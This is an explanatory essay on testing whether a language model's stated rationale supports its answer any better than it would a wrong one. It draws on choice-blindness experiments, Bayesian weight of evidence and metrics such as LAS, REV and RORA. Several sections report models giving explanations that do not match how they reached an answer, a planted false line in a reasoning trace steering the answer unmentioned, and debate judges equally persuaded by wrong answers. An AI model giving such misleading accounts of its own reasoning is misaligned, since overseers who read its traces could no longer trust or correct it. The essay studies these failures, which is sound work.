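# Testing whether a stated rationale would have justified the wrong answers just as well

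## What a rationale is and why sounding right is not enough

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models and usually give a reason with each answer. A *rationale* is text offered as the reason for an answer, whether the model writes it before or after the answer. People use rationales to decide whether to believe an answer, and safety researchers read them for signs that a model is misbehaving. Both uses depend on the rationale being evidence of something, which it isn't if the model could have written an equally good rationale for a wrong answer.

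Take an invented question. A boat loaded with scrap iron floats in a closed canal lock. The crew throws the iron overboard and it sinks. Does the water level in the lock (a) rise, (b) stay the same or (c) fall? Here is one rationale:

> The level stays the same. The lock holds the same boat, iron and water as before, and the iron has only moved from the boat to the bottom.

And here is another:

> The level falls. While the iron is aboard, the boat has to push aside enough water to match the iron's weight. On the bottom, the iron pushes aside only its own volume, which is far less, because iron is much denser than water.

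The answer is (c). A tonne of iron in the boat displaces a cubic meter of water, and the same iron on the bottom displaces about an eighth of that. But the rationale for (b) contains no false statement apart from its conclusion. Nothing has flowed in or out, and the iron has only moved, but both facts would be just as true if the level had risen or fallen. The gap is fairly easy to spot with the two rationales side by side. Someone who saw only the one for (b) would have read a short, confident argument whose checkable facts were all correct.

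### How models produce rationales

A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and each new token depends on all the text before it. So it matters whether the model writes its reasons or its answer first.

In a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, the model writes its reasons before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting one. A user can tell the model to think step by step, or developers can train it with rewards or worked examples until it does so without being told. In the paper's example, the model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It works out in the trace that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Because the steps are already in the text when the model writes its answer, they can influence the answer, and the model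 may need them to solve a hard problem.

Users often don't see the trace itself. Several companies instead show them a summary that a model writes from the trace, and this summary can drop or tidy up parts of it.

In the remaining case, the user asks for an explanation after the model has answered. The answer is then part of the text the model is continuing, and the natural continuation is a passage supporting that answer, whatever led to it. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the sum 36 + 59. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as children learn at school, and didn't mention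 the lookup.

*Post-hoc rationalization* is writing reasons for a conclusion that was settled on other grounds. A reasoning trace can be post-hoc in this sense even though it comes before the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine someone inserting the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the triangle problem. A model may copy the sum into its last step and conclude 32 cm without mentioning where the number came from. The planted line then decided the answer, although the trace reads as if the model had worked it out.

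### Faithful, plausible and discriminating

A rationale is *faithful* if it gives a true account of what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues set four requirements for this. The stated steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on something else, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic. They do not require a description of every internal computation. The requirement about standards fits awkwardly with the others, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly, and a true account of that reasoning would be faithful even though it is a poor argument.

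A rationale is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, so plausibility depends on the reader. The argument that nothing has flowed in or out of the lock will convince many people but very few physicists. A rationale is *discriminating* if it supports its answer more than it supports the alternatives. Probability theory can make this comparison exact.

A rationale can have any one of these properties without the other two, as the lock question shows:

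- **Faithful only.** A model answers (b) and writes, "The last four answers were (b), so this one probably is too." If that really is why it chose (b), the account is true. But nobody would accept it as a reason about water, and it would have served any answer printed in second place.
- **Plausible only.** A model answers (b) because the user hinted at (b), and then writes that nothing has flowed in or out. The text convinces many readers, hides the hint and fits all three answers.
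- **Discriminating only.** A model recalls from its training data that the answer to this puzzle is (c) and adds the bare line "density of iron > density of water, hence (c)". Most readers will get nothing from it, and density played no part in the recall. Still, density is exactly the fact that matters: had the cargo been timber, which floats, the level would have stayed the same.

Whether a reader needs a discriminating rationale or a faithful one depends on what the reader is trying to find out. Barez and colleagues describe, and then dispute, a medical example that some researchers use to defend unfaithful rationales. In it, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can still check it against the patient. Barez and colleagues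 object that such explanations invite too much trust and can hide systematic errors. Both sides have a point. A discriminating rationale is good enough for the doctor, who wants to know whether this diagnosis is right, but an engineer who wants to know how the model will handle the next patient needs a faithful one.

Plausibility is the only one of the three that a reader can judge by how convincing the text is, so it is tempting to substitute it for the others. In a survey of 1,000 papers about chain of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Barez and colleagues counted 217 whose methods or safety arguments depend on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. The overall count is rough because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts, though the medical papers were also checked by hand.

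### Ready explanations for false findings

People had this problem long before language models existed. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War, and gave readers a list of its findings. Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* reproduces three of them: better educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms than less educated men, men from rural backgrounds were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the climate of the South Sea Islands.

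None of this seems to need a study. Southerners are used to heat. Country men, in the version that Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor* retells, were used to grueling labor and harsh living standards. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend so much money establishing things that were so obvious, and then revealed that every statement was the direct opposite of what the study had found. (For the climate this overstates things a little: Southerners did no better than Northerners, which is not the same as doing worse.)

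The real findings come with ready explanations as well. Yang's *Is Common Sense Truly Sensible?* takes one from a book by the sociologist Duncan Watts, the explanation that city men were used to crowds, a chain of command and strict dress codes, so of course they adjusted better to the army. The explanation for the false finding can itself be true. Rural recruits may well have been used to hardship, but nobody could work out from that which group was in better spirits, because an equally good fact favored the city men and there was no way to weigh the two without data.

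Lazarsfeld relied on his readers to notice their own reactions and did not measure them. Two later studies measured such reactions, both using findings about classroom teaching. Townsend (1995), in *Effects of Accuracy and Plausibility in Predicting Results of Research Findings*, gave 220 students of educational psychology 16 findings, half of them real and half false, some alone and some with a plausible supporting statement. The students were as likely to predict the false findings as the real ones, and a supporting statement tended to make them agree with a finding. The experienced teachers among the participants responded much like everyone else.

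Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, was a larger study, with 12 findings and 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some volunteers picked the real finding from a pair of opposites. Others read a single finding, either real or reversed, with or without an explanation, and all of them rated how obvious the finding was. The result was milder than Townsend's, in that people could not *always* tell the real findings from their opposites. But here too, an explanation tended to make a finding seem more obvious.

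### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often fail to explain even their own choices accurately, because they have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Although their article became one of the most cited in its field, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) could find no experimental program that continued the work, so they offered their own method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*.

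They had introduced that method a year earlier. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs. Each photograph had a card with the other face hidden behind it, and the experimenter slid that card across the table while a sleeve covered the original. Participants then had to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

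Most of them did so without noticing the swap. Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) on the spot, and no more than 26% when counting every form of detection, including what came out in interviews afterwards. They detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the paired faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*, and other researchers have since looked for it in language models.

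The reasons matter more here than the detection rate. Three raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty. Reasons for swapped and real choices scored the same on all three scales. The scores were near the middle of the scale, so the match wasn't simply due to empty answers in both conditions. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Those features cannot have been why they chose her. Others gave reasons general enough to apply to either face. Still others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so the real choice did occasionally influence the reasons.

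Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. A larger limitation is that the choices were trivial, and people may not defend the wrong house or the wrong spouse as readily. Johansson and colleagues also draw no conclusion about what causes the effect. They raise, as a radical reading, the possibility that people normally invent their reasons, and that the claim that a reason is truthful is the one that needs arguing for. The experiment does not establish this, but it does show that the confidence and detail of a stated reason did not indicate whether the speaker had made the choice.

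### Two ways to check

The obvious remedy is to check whether a rationale still works when the answer changes. Wang (2026) proposes a similar test in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* for language models that explain people's decisions. If a system can write equally plausible and psychologically informed reasons after simply being given the decision, those qualities are no evidence that any system has found the real reasons. One of Wang's suggested checks is to withhold or swap the outcome and see whether the explanation still holds up.

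There are two basic ways to change the answer. In the first, which this report calls the *fixed-rationale test*, an examiner keeps the text of the rationale and asks whether it supports another answer just as well. The observation that nothing has flowed in or out of the lock fails this test, because it fits a falling water level as well as a steady one.

In the *swapped-answer test*, the examiner gives the same writer the same question but a different answer to defend, then checks whether the new rationale is as good as the old one. Johansson and colleagues in effect ran this test whenever they handed a participant the wrong photograph.

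## How much a rationale should count as evidence for its answer

Suppose a reader thinks a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, then reads a convincing rationale for it. How much more confident the reader should become depends on how often the model writes equally convincing rationales for wrong answers, which the rationale itself doesn't show.

Suppose a model answers 100 similar questions and gets 60 right. If it produces a convincing rationale for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, then 54 right answers and 32 wrong answers come with one. A reader who sees a convincing rationale should therefore be about 63% confident in the answer (54 out of 86), up from 60% without it. If the model produces a convincing rationale for only 20% of its wrong answers, the counts are 54 and 8, and the reader should be about 87% confident.

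### The odds form

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of an answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating on evidence, then gives:

> odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of such a rationale if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. If those probabilities are 90% and 80%, the ratio is 1.125, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 1.5 (60%) to about 1.69 (63%). If they are 90% and 20%, the ratio is 4.5, which raises the same starting odds to 6.75 (87%).

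A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's confidence at 60%, so a rationale that doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers is no evidence for or against its answer. But the lack of a convincing rationale can count against an answer. If the model can convincingly defend only 20% of its wrong answers, 38 of the 100 answers come without a convincing rationale, and only 6 of those are right.

Alan Turing used this ratio for codebreaking in 1940 or 1941 and called it the factor in favor of a hypothesis, according to *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) by the statistician I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941. The codebreakers worked with the logarithm of the factor so that a clerk could add the scores from many pieces of evidence instead of multiplying factors. Good calls this logarithm the *weight of evidence*, a phrase the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce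 had used in 1878. Turing measured it in decibans, or tenths of a ban, a unit named after the town of Banbury, where a printer had produced the scoring sheets. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest weight that human intuition can notice. The ratio of 1.125 comes to half a deciban, which is at that limit, and the ratio of 4.5 comes to six and a half.

In *Weight of Evidence*, a later survey, Good could not see how anything could bear on the weight of evidence for a person's guilt except the probability of the evidence if the person is guilty and its probability if the person is innocent. He also required the final probability of guilt to depend only on the initial probability and the weight. From these premises he derived that the weight depends only on the ratio of the first probability of the evidence to the second, and rises with it. Testing rationales only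 on right answers therefore can't show how much a rationale should raise our trust in an answer. If a model writes a convincing rationale for 90% of its right answers, its rationales may be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how often it writes one for its wrong answers.

The survey also includes a theorem, due to Turing, that the average factor in favor of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. In the first example, 80% of wrong answers come with a convincing rationale, which multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.125. The other 20% lack one, which multiplies the odds by 0.5, because 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones lack a convincing rationale. The average factor for wrong answers is therefore (0.8 × 1.125) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 1. An examiner can use this to check a reader by showing them many wrong answers with rationales. If the reader's odds rise by an average factor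 well above 1, the reader is giving rationales too much weight.

### Scoring a single rationale

The fixed-rationale test needs a number for one particular text. Let x be the question, r the rationale, y the answer it defends and y′ the strongest rival, meaning the alternative that the reader finds most likely. Write p(y|x) for the reader's probability for y before reading the rationale and p(y|x,r) for the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives

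> p(y|x,r) = p(r|x,y) × p(y|x) / p(r|x)

and the same with y′ in place of y. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels p(r|x), the overall probability of the text. Taking logarithms and moving the starting odds to the left gives

> log( p(y|x,r) / p(y′|x,r) ) − log( p(y|x) / p(y′|x) ) = log( p(r|x,y) / p(r|x,y′) )

The left side is the fixed-rationale measure, or how far the text moved the reader from y′ toward y. The right side is the weight of evidence the text provides for y against y′. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of one exact paragraph, but with this equation an examiner only has to ask the reader for the probabilities of y and y′ before and after reading the text. Good makes a similar point about courtrooms, where the probability of the exact evidence is tiny under either hypothesis but people can still judge the ratio.

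Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, brought Good's weight of evidence into research on explaining a model's predictions. In their example, taking a patient's fever into account roughly doubles the odds of flu, but that doubling doesn't indicate how common flu is. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) used the same identity for explanations that score how much each input feature mattered. Subtracting the starting odds keeps a reader's prior opinion from being counted as an effect of the text. Otherwise, any rationale for an answer the reader already believed would look like strong evidence.

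In the example of the boat in the lock, a reader gives 20% to a rising water level, 50% to a steady one and 30% to a falling one before reading any argument. After reading the argument about weight and volume, the reader gives 5%, 15% and 80%. The odds of falling against steady go from 0.6 to 5.3, a factor of about 8.9, or nine and a half decibans. A careful reader who sees only the argument that nothing has flowed in or out keeps the original probabilities, so that rationale scores zero.

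A rationale should be judged by how well it supports its answer over the strongest rival, because it can look good just by ruling out a weaker one. Suppose a rationale for the falling level shows only that the level can't rise. The reader drops the 20% probability of a rise and rescales the rest, so the probability of a fall goes from 30% to 37.5%. The falling level's odds against all the alternatives together improve by a factor of 1.4, but its odds against the steady level don't change.

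Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the weight of a body of evidence is the sum of the weights of its pieces, each judged in light of the ones before it. An examiner can therefore reveal a rationale one sentence at a time and see which sentences shift the reader's odds. In the argument for the falling level, the sentence about the floating boat could just as well have opened an argument for a rising one, so most of the shift should come with the next sentence, about the iron on the bottom.

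The score depends on whose probabilities are used. A less careful reader might jump from 50% to 80% for the steady level on hearing that nothing has flowed in or out, and would then give a worthless argument a high score. The same problem arises if the reader is a language model. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that a ratio computed from a statistical model may not reflect the true distribution of the data, and counts as weight of evidence only if it is properly calibrated. The reader's calibration can be checked against known answers. A factor of 4, for example, should be four times as common among rationales for right answers as among those for wrong ones. A rationale that names its answer without supporting it can also get an inflated score, a problem called label leakage.

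### Scoring a writer

In the swapped-answer test, a reader scores the writer's rationales for the right answer and for a wrong one without knowing which answer is right. The measure is the chance that the right answer's rationale gets the higher score, counting a tie as half. At 0.5, a higher score is no evidence that the answer is right. At 1, the right answer's rationale always scores higher, and below 0.5, the wrong answers' rationales score higher more often.

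The table works this out for a reader who only marks each rationale as convincing or not, and who starts at 60%.

| Right answers with a convincing rationale | Wrong answers with one | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after reading one | Swapped-answer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 63% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 73% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% | 0.85 |

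The last two columns don't always move together. A writer who produces a convincing rationale for 10% of right answers and for no wrong answers also scores 0.55, but a convincing rationale from this writer guarantees that the answer is right. The swapped-answer measure averages over everything the writer produces, so a low average can hide a few rationales that are strong evidence for their answers. It also requires questions whose answers the examiner already knows. The fixed-rationale measure doesn't, because a reader can report a shift in opinion without an answer key, although checking whether that reader judges rationales well does require one.

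### Theories that explain everything

The idea behind both tests is much older than language models. The philosopher Karl Popper traced his version to 1919, when he was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled describing to Adler a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that with this case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Each "confirmation" had shown only that Adler could interpret the case in the light of his theory.

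Popper imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both suffered from inferiority feelings, since one needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. The Freudian and Adlerian explanations fail in different ways, though Popper used them to make a single point. The Adlerian explanation would fail a fixed-rationale test, because "he felt inferior" fits both men. The Freudian explanations might each pass, since repression and sublimation are different diagnoses. A swapped-answer test would pick up the suspicious fact that the same theorist has a diagnosis ready for each outcome.

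Popper contrasted Freud's and Adler's theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a particular amount. If astronomers at the 1919 eclipse had found no such shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper thought that a good theory rules out some outcomes, and that fitting every outcome is a weakness, though a theory's admirers see it as a strength. He was proposing a test of whether a theory is scientific, not whether it is true. He thought much of what Freud and Adler had seen was important and might one day become testable.

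Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applied the idea to his own thinking in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007). Someone in a chat room asked for advice about a friend with chest pains, saying that paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and driven away. Yudkowsky doubted that paramedics would do that, but he remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and concluded that the friend must be fine. The friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky had explained an event that never happened, and he described the lesson in terms close to a likelihood ratio of 1: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." He had noticed that his explanation felt a little forced, and thought he should have taken that feeling seriously. Someone reading a finished rationale doesn't get that warning, because only the writer could have felt the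 explanation being forced.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as testable. In a 2009 talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, he used the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia's seasons refute it. But a Greek who learned this could have changed the myth so that Demeter banishes the heat to the other hemisphere. Deutsch also offered a rival myth that accounts for the same seasons, in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring for revenge, cooling the underworld by releasing its heat to the surface. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation because no small change to it would let the tilt produce the same season in both hemispheres.

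The tests for rationales vary the answer, while Deutsch varies the story and keeps the facts fixed. His later paper, *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), connects the two by counting an explanation as bad if someone could easily adapt it to account for anything. But neither he nor Popper would accept the odds form. Deutsch builds a scientific method without degrees of belief, in which results that agree with a theory do not support it, and he notes that Popper also rejected confirmation outright. Good, by contrast, held that weight of evidence meets Popper's own requirements for a measure of corroboration. However that dispute is settled for physics, someone deciding how far to rely on a chatbot's answer needs degrees of belief, because a rule that only eliminates bad rationales would treat ratios of 1.8 and 4.5 alike.

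### Wang's weaker rationalizers

The denominator of a rationale's likelihood ratio depends on how equally good text could arise without the answer, or the account, being right. Wang lists such ways for models that explain people's decisions. One system predicts choices from patterns and offers no explanation, and another adds a narrator that puts the predicted choice into words. The others are a narrator given only the outcome, a system that retrieves textbook psychology or published experiments, and a generator that developers have tuned to please judges. Wang calls these weaker "rationalizers", and passing an evaluation that any of them could pass is no evidence that a model explains decisions.

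Wang requires researchers to name what an account is supposed to be right about, choose evidence suited to that target, separate the account from its weaker rivals, and limit the claim to the task and population studied. In Wang's example, a model predicts how people choose between gambles and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. Accurate predictions are evidence that the model can predict, and coherent reasons are evidence that it can write rationales. To show that it can also explain the choices, the researchers would need a test such as pairs of gambles on which loss aversion implies one choice and general dislike of risk implies another, or a change in what counts as a loss. A model that only explained choices after seeing them could cite loss aversion every time, but it would have no way to get the new cases right.

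Wang does not quantify any of this and declines to set a universal threshold, since the right measure depends on the claim. Gaze tracking may suit a claim about attention in visual choices, but it would not help someone studying policy decisions from archives. The requirement still serves as a denominator, because researchers must say which rival they have ruled out, and their evidence is only as strong as that rival. A model that outperforms a narrator with no knowledge of psychology may still do no better than a narrator with a textbook.

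### Does defending a wrong answer on request prove anything?

A model that defends wrong answers well when an examiner assigns them hasn't been shown to have used that skill to write the rationale being evaluated. Similarly, a mathematician's ability to write a plausible false proof on request doesn't make their published proofs worthless.

The objection is correct as a claim about where this rationale came from, but the reader usually can't see where it came from. The model could have written the same paragraph because it worked the answer out, because the user hinted at the answer, or because someone told it to defend the answer. The reader needs to know how often a wrong answer would come with text this good, and that could be very often if the writer can defend anything. The mathematician's skill at defending claims doesn't create the same problem, because other mathematicians check the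 steps. For them, the relevant rate is the share of false claims whose proofs survive checking, which is tiny however well the author can bluff. A reader who can't check the steps, and can judge only how persuasive the text is, has no such protection.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about measurement. In everyday use, the likelihood ratio depends on the model's own wrong answers, but the swapped-answer test uses wrong answers assigned by an examiner. Suppose the model writes convincing rationales for 80% of assigned wrong answers but only 20% of its own mistakes. A reader who knows that nobody assigned the answer should use the 20% figure and raise their confidence in the answer from 60% to 87%. A reader who thinks that half the wrong answers they see are assigned and half are the model's own should use 50% and raise their confidence to 73%.

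A model's own mistakes may not be easier to spot, however. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had one language model argue for an answer while another, the judge, could ask it questions before deciding. In one version, the arguing model chose its own answer, and the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. The judge's conviction was therefore no evidence that the answer was correct. Letting the model choose is closer to ordinary use than assigning it an answer, though the researchers still told it to persuade.

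Other evidence suggests that assigning a model an answer could make its arguments look weaker or stronger than when it makes a mistake unprompted, depending on whether the examiner counts wins or grades quality. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded where four models stood on subjective questions, such as moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model also gave consistent answers to reworded versions. In debates over those questions, models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the side they had already taken, as a model does when it makes an honest mistake. But when a different model compared pairs of arguments by the same writer, it rated those against the writer's own position higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. Because these questions have no agreed right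 answers, the study can't show how a position's correctness affects the arguments for it, only how the writer's belief in it does.

The objection still holds when an investigator wants to accuse a model of making up a particular rationale after the fact, because being able to do so doesn't show that it did. It also holds when the reader knows how the text was produced, or has good figures for how persuasively the model argues for wrong answers it reached on its own. Those figures should then replace the ones from assigned answers.

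### Why passing proves neither truth nor faithfulness

A high likelihood ratio raises the odds that an answer is right, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds. With a ratio of 4.5, an answer that started with a 60% chance of being right still has about a one in eight chance of being wrong. For an answer that started at 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2, so it is still twice as likely to be wrong as right.

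A rationale can also single out its answer with a false statement. "The level rises, because iron pushes aside more water on the bottom than it does in the boat" would support only the rising level if its premise were true, so a reader who doesn't know the premise is false will give it an excellent score. Deutsch likewise allows that a good scientific explanation can be less true than a bad one. Calibration helps on average, because a reader who keeps accepting false premises will do badly against an answer key, but it can't guarantee that any single verdict is right.

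Neither measure can establish that a rationale is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The fixed-rationale measure uses only a question, a text, two answers and a reader, so it gives the same score to a model that works through the weights and volumes and to one that remembers the answer and adds the same explanation afterwards. The swapped-answer measure does involve the writer, but only through the text it produces. A model that copied every answer from a hidden key would still score close to 1 if it wrote sound arguments for the right answers and weak ones for the wrong answers, even though its rationales never mentioned the key.

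## Measuring whether a fixed rationale points to one answer

The fixed-rationale test compares a reader's opinion before and after reading the rationale. Collecting thousands of these opinions from people is slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly used a second language model as the reader. Their measures differ mainly in how they treat a rationale that reveals its answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers that the water level in the lock falls, and offers one of three rationales:

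- Empty: "The laws of physics settle the matter."
- Leaking: "When the crew throws the iron overboard, the water level falls."
- Informative: "In the boat, the iron pushes aside its own weight in water. On the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, which is far less."

All scores for the lock question are invented.

### Simulatability and label leakage

*Simulatability* is how well a reader can predict what a model will answer. To find out what a rationale contributes, an examiner asks the reader for two predictions, one from the question alone and one from the question and the rationale:

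> simulatability gain = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

The reader has to predict the model's answer, right or wrong, so a rationale for a wrong answer can also get full marks.

Given only the lock question, the reader assigns a 50% probability to a steady level and 30% to a falling one, as before, and so wrongly predicts that the model said "steady". The empty rationale doesn't change these probabilities, so its gain is 0. The informative rationale raises the probability of "falling" to 80%, so the reader now predicts correctly and the gain is 1. The leaking rationale also gains 1, because it raises that probability to 99%, even though it gives no reason for the answer. This problem is called *label leakage*, since researchers in this area often call the answer a "label". A model could make its answers perfectly predictable by stating them at the end of every rationale.

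An examiner can't simply discard rationales that leak the answer, because good explanations leak it too. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 85% of human explanations for a set of commonsense questions gave the answer away, as did about 97% of those for questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

### Separating the leaks

Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the reader. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the rationale, so that the same reader could later make predictions from either one or from both. A rationale counts as leaking if the reader can predict the model's answer from it without the question. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) then gives leaking and non-leaking rationales equal weight, however many there are of each:

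> LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking rationales + average gain of non-leaking rationales)

Suppose the reader can't infer "falls" from the informative rationale without seeing the lock question, so it counts as non-leaking. On 100 similar questions, one model writes 90 leaking rationales and 10 empty ones, while another writes 90 leaking and 10 informative ones. Their simulatability gains are 0.9 and 1, but their LAS scores are 0.5 and 1. The adjustment penalizes the first model for its empty rationales, although each leaking rationale still gets full marks within its group.

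The adjustment made a large difference. On the commonsense questions, the reader reached 92.3% accuracy when given rationales that one model wrote with its answer in view, slightly above the 90.1% it reached with human explanations. But the model's rationales had an LAS of −1.3 points, against 14.7 for the human explanations, which suggests that the reader's high accuracy came largely from leaks.

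LAS is less reliable when nearly all rationales leak the answer. In the task about whether one sentence follows from another, only 3% of human explanations don't leak, yet they determine half the score. The leak detector, T5, also misses many leaks. When three of the researchers took the reader's place for 600 rationales, they could predict the answer from the rationale alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking. Asking crowd workers to rate rationales doesn't solve the problem, because their ratings followed leakage more closely than any other measure in the study and did not track LAS.

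### Writing with and without the answer in view

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, asked whether a model's rationales point more clearly to the right answer when the model answers before writing them. They trained one T5 model to write a rationale from the question alone and another to write its answer and then a rationale. A separate model, trained on human rationales, had to pick the right answer from the list of options using the rationale but not the question.

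On commonsense questions with three options, it was right 53.5% of the time with rationales written from the question alone, 62.0% with rationales written after an answer, and 84.8% with human ones. Writing the rationale after an answer raised accuracy by about 8 points on a five-option version of the questions, but by only 1.4 points on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

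Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave a reader the question with and without each rationale. On the three-option questions, human rationales raised the reader's accuracy by 21.3 points. The models' rationales lowered it by 6.2 points if the model had written its answer first and by 12.1 if it hadn't. The researchers scored the reader against the right answer, so a rationale that argued well for a wrong answer could lower its accuracy. The losses therefore don't show that the rationales failed to support the models' answers.

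Seeing the answer helps a model write a rationale that points to it, but that isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since a model writing to fit an answer should produce such a rationale whatever led to the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for a link between answers and rationales inside the model that produced both. They checked whether noise in the input disrupted the two to a similar degree, and whether the same input words influenced both. The model did well on both checks, but they consider such a link necessary for faithfulness, not proof of it.

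Even good rationales often need to be read with the question. On the five-option questions, human rationales alone gave 68.6% accuracy, and adding the question raised this to 80.8%. For example, one human rationale from the three-option version was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", which is hard to use without knowing that the question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do.

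### Subtracting a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compared each rationale with a vacuous one that merely turns the question and answer into a statement. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it was "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one evaluator to recover the answer y from this restatement b, and another to recover it from the restatement and the rationale r together. The score is the difference between the log probabilities that the two evaluators give the answer:

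> REV = log p(y|r,b) − log p(y|b)

In the lock example, the restatement is the leaking rationale. Suppose the evaluator assigns "falls" a probability of only 60% after reading it, because without the original question it can't determine which part of the sentence was the answer. Adding the empty rationale, or the leaking one again, leaves the probability at 60%, so both score 0. The informative rationale raises it to 90% and scores log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41 in natural logarithms. A rationale that points to a different answer scores below zero.

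On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with detailed human explanations, vacuous restatements scored low on REV but quite high on LAS. REV can still be positive for a rationale that supports a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

The method fails if the restatement already reveals the answer. If the evaluator had assigned "falls" a probability of 98% from the restatement alone, no rationale could have scored more than 0.02. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports another weakness. A "rationale" consisting only of the question scored a high 0.436 on REV, presumably because the evaluator could compare the question with the restatement and see which part was the answer.

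### Training the evaluator to ignore leaks

Jiang and colleagues' own measure, RORA, lets the evaluator see the question but trains it to ignore leaks:

1. A very small model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone, and the researchers identify the words it relies on. They chose a small model because it can't learn to follow the reasoning and has to depend on giveaways.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, leaving most of the rationale alone. In one copy, "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", while the correct answer stays the same.
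3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty if rescaling its predictions would improve them on any one copy. Giveaway words that help on one copy mislead on another, so the evaluator learns to disregard them.

The score compares this evaluator with one that sees only the question x:

> RORA = average of [log p(y|x,r) − log p(y|x)]

For the lock question, an evaluator that ignores leaks stays at 30% after reading the empty or the leaking rationale, so both rationales score 0. The informative rationale raises the evaluator to 80% and scores log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98.

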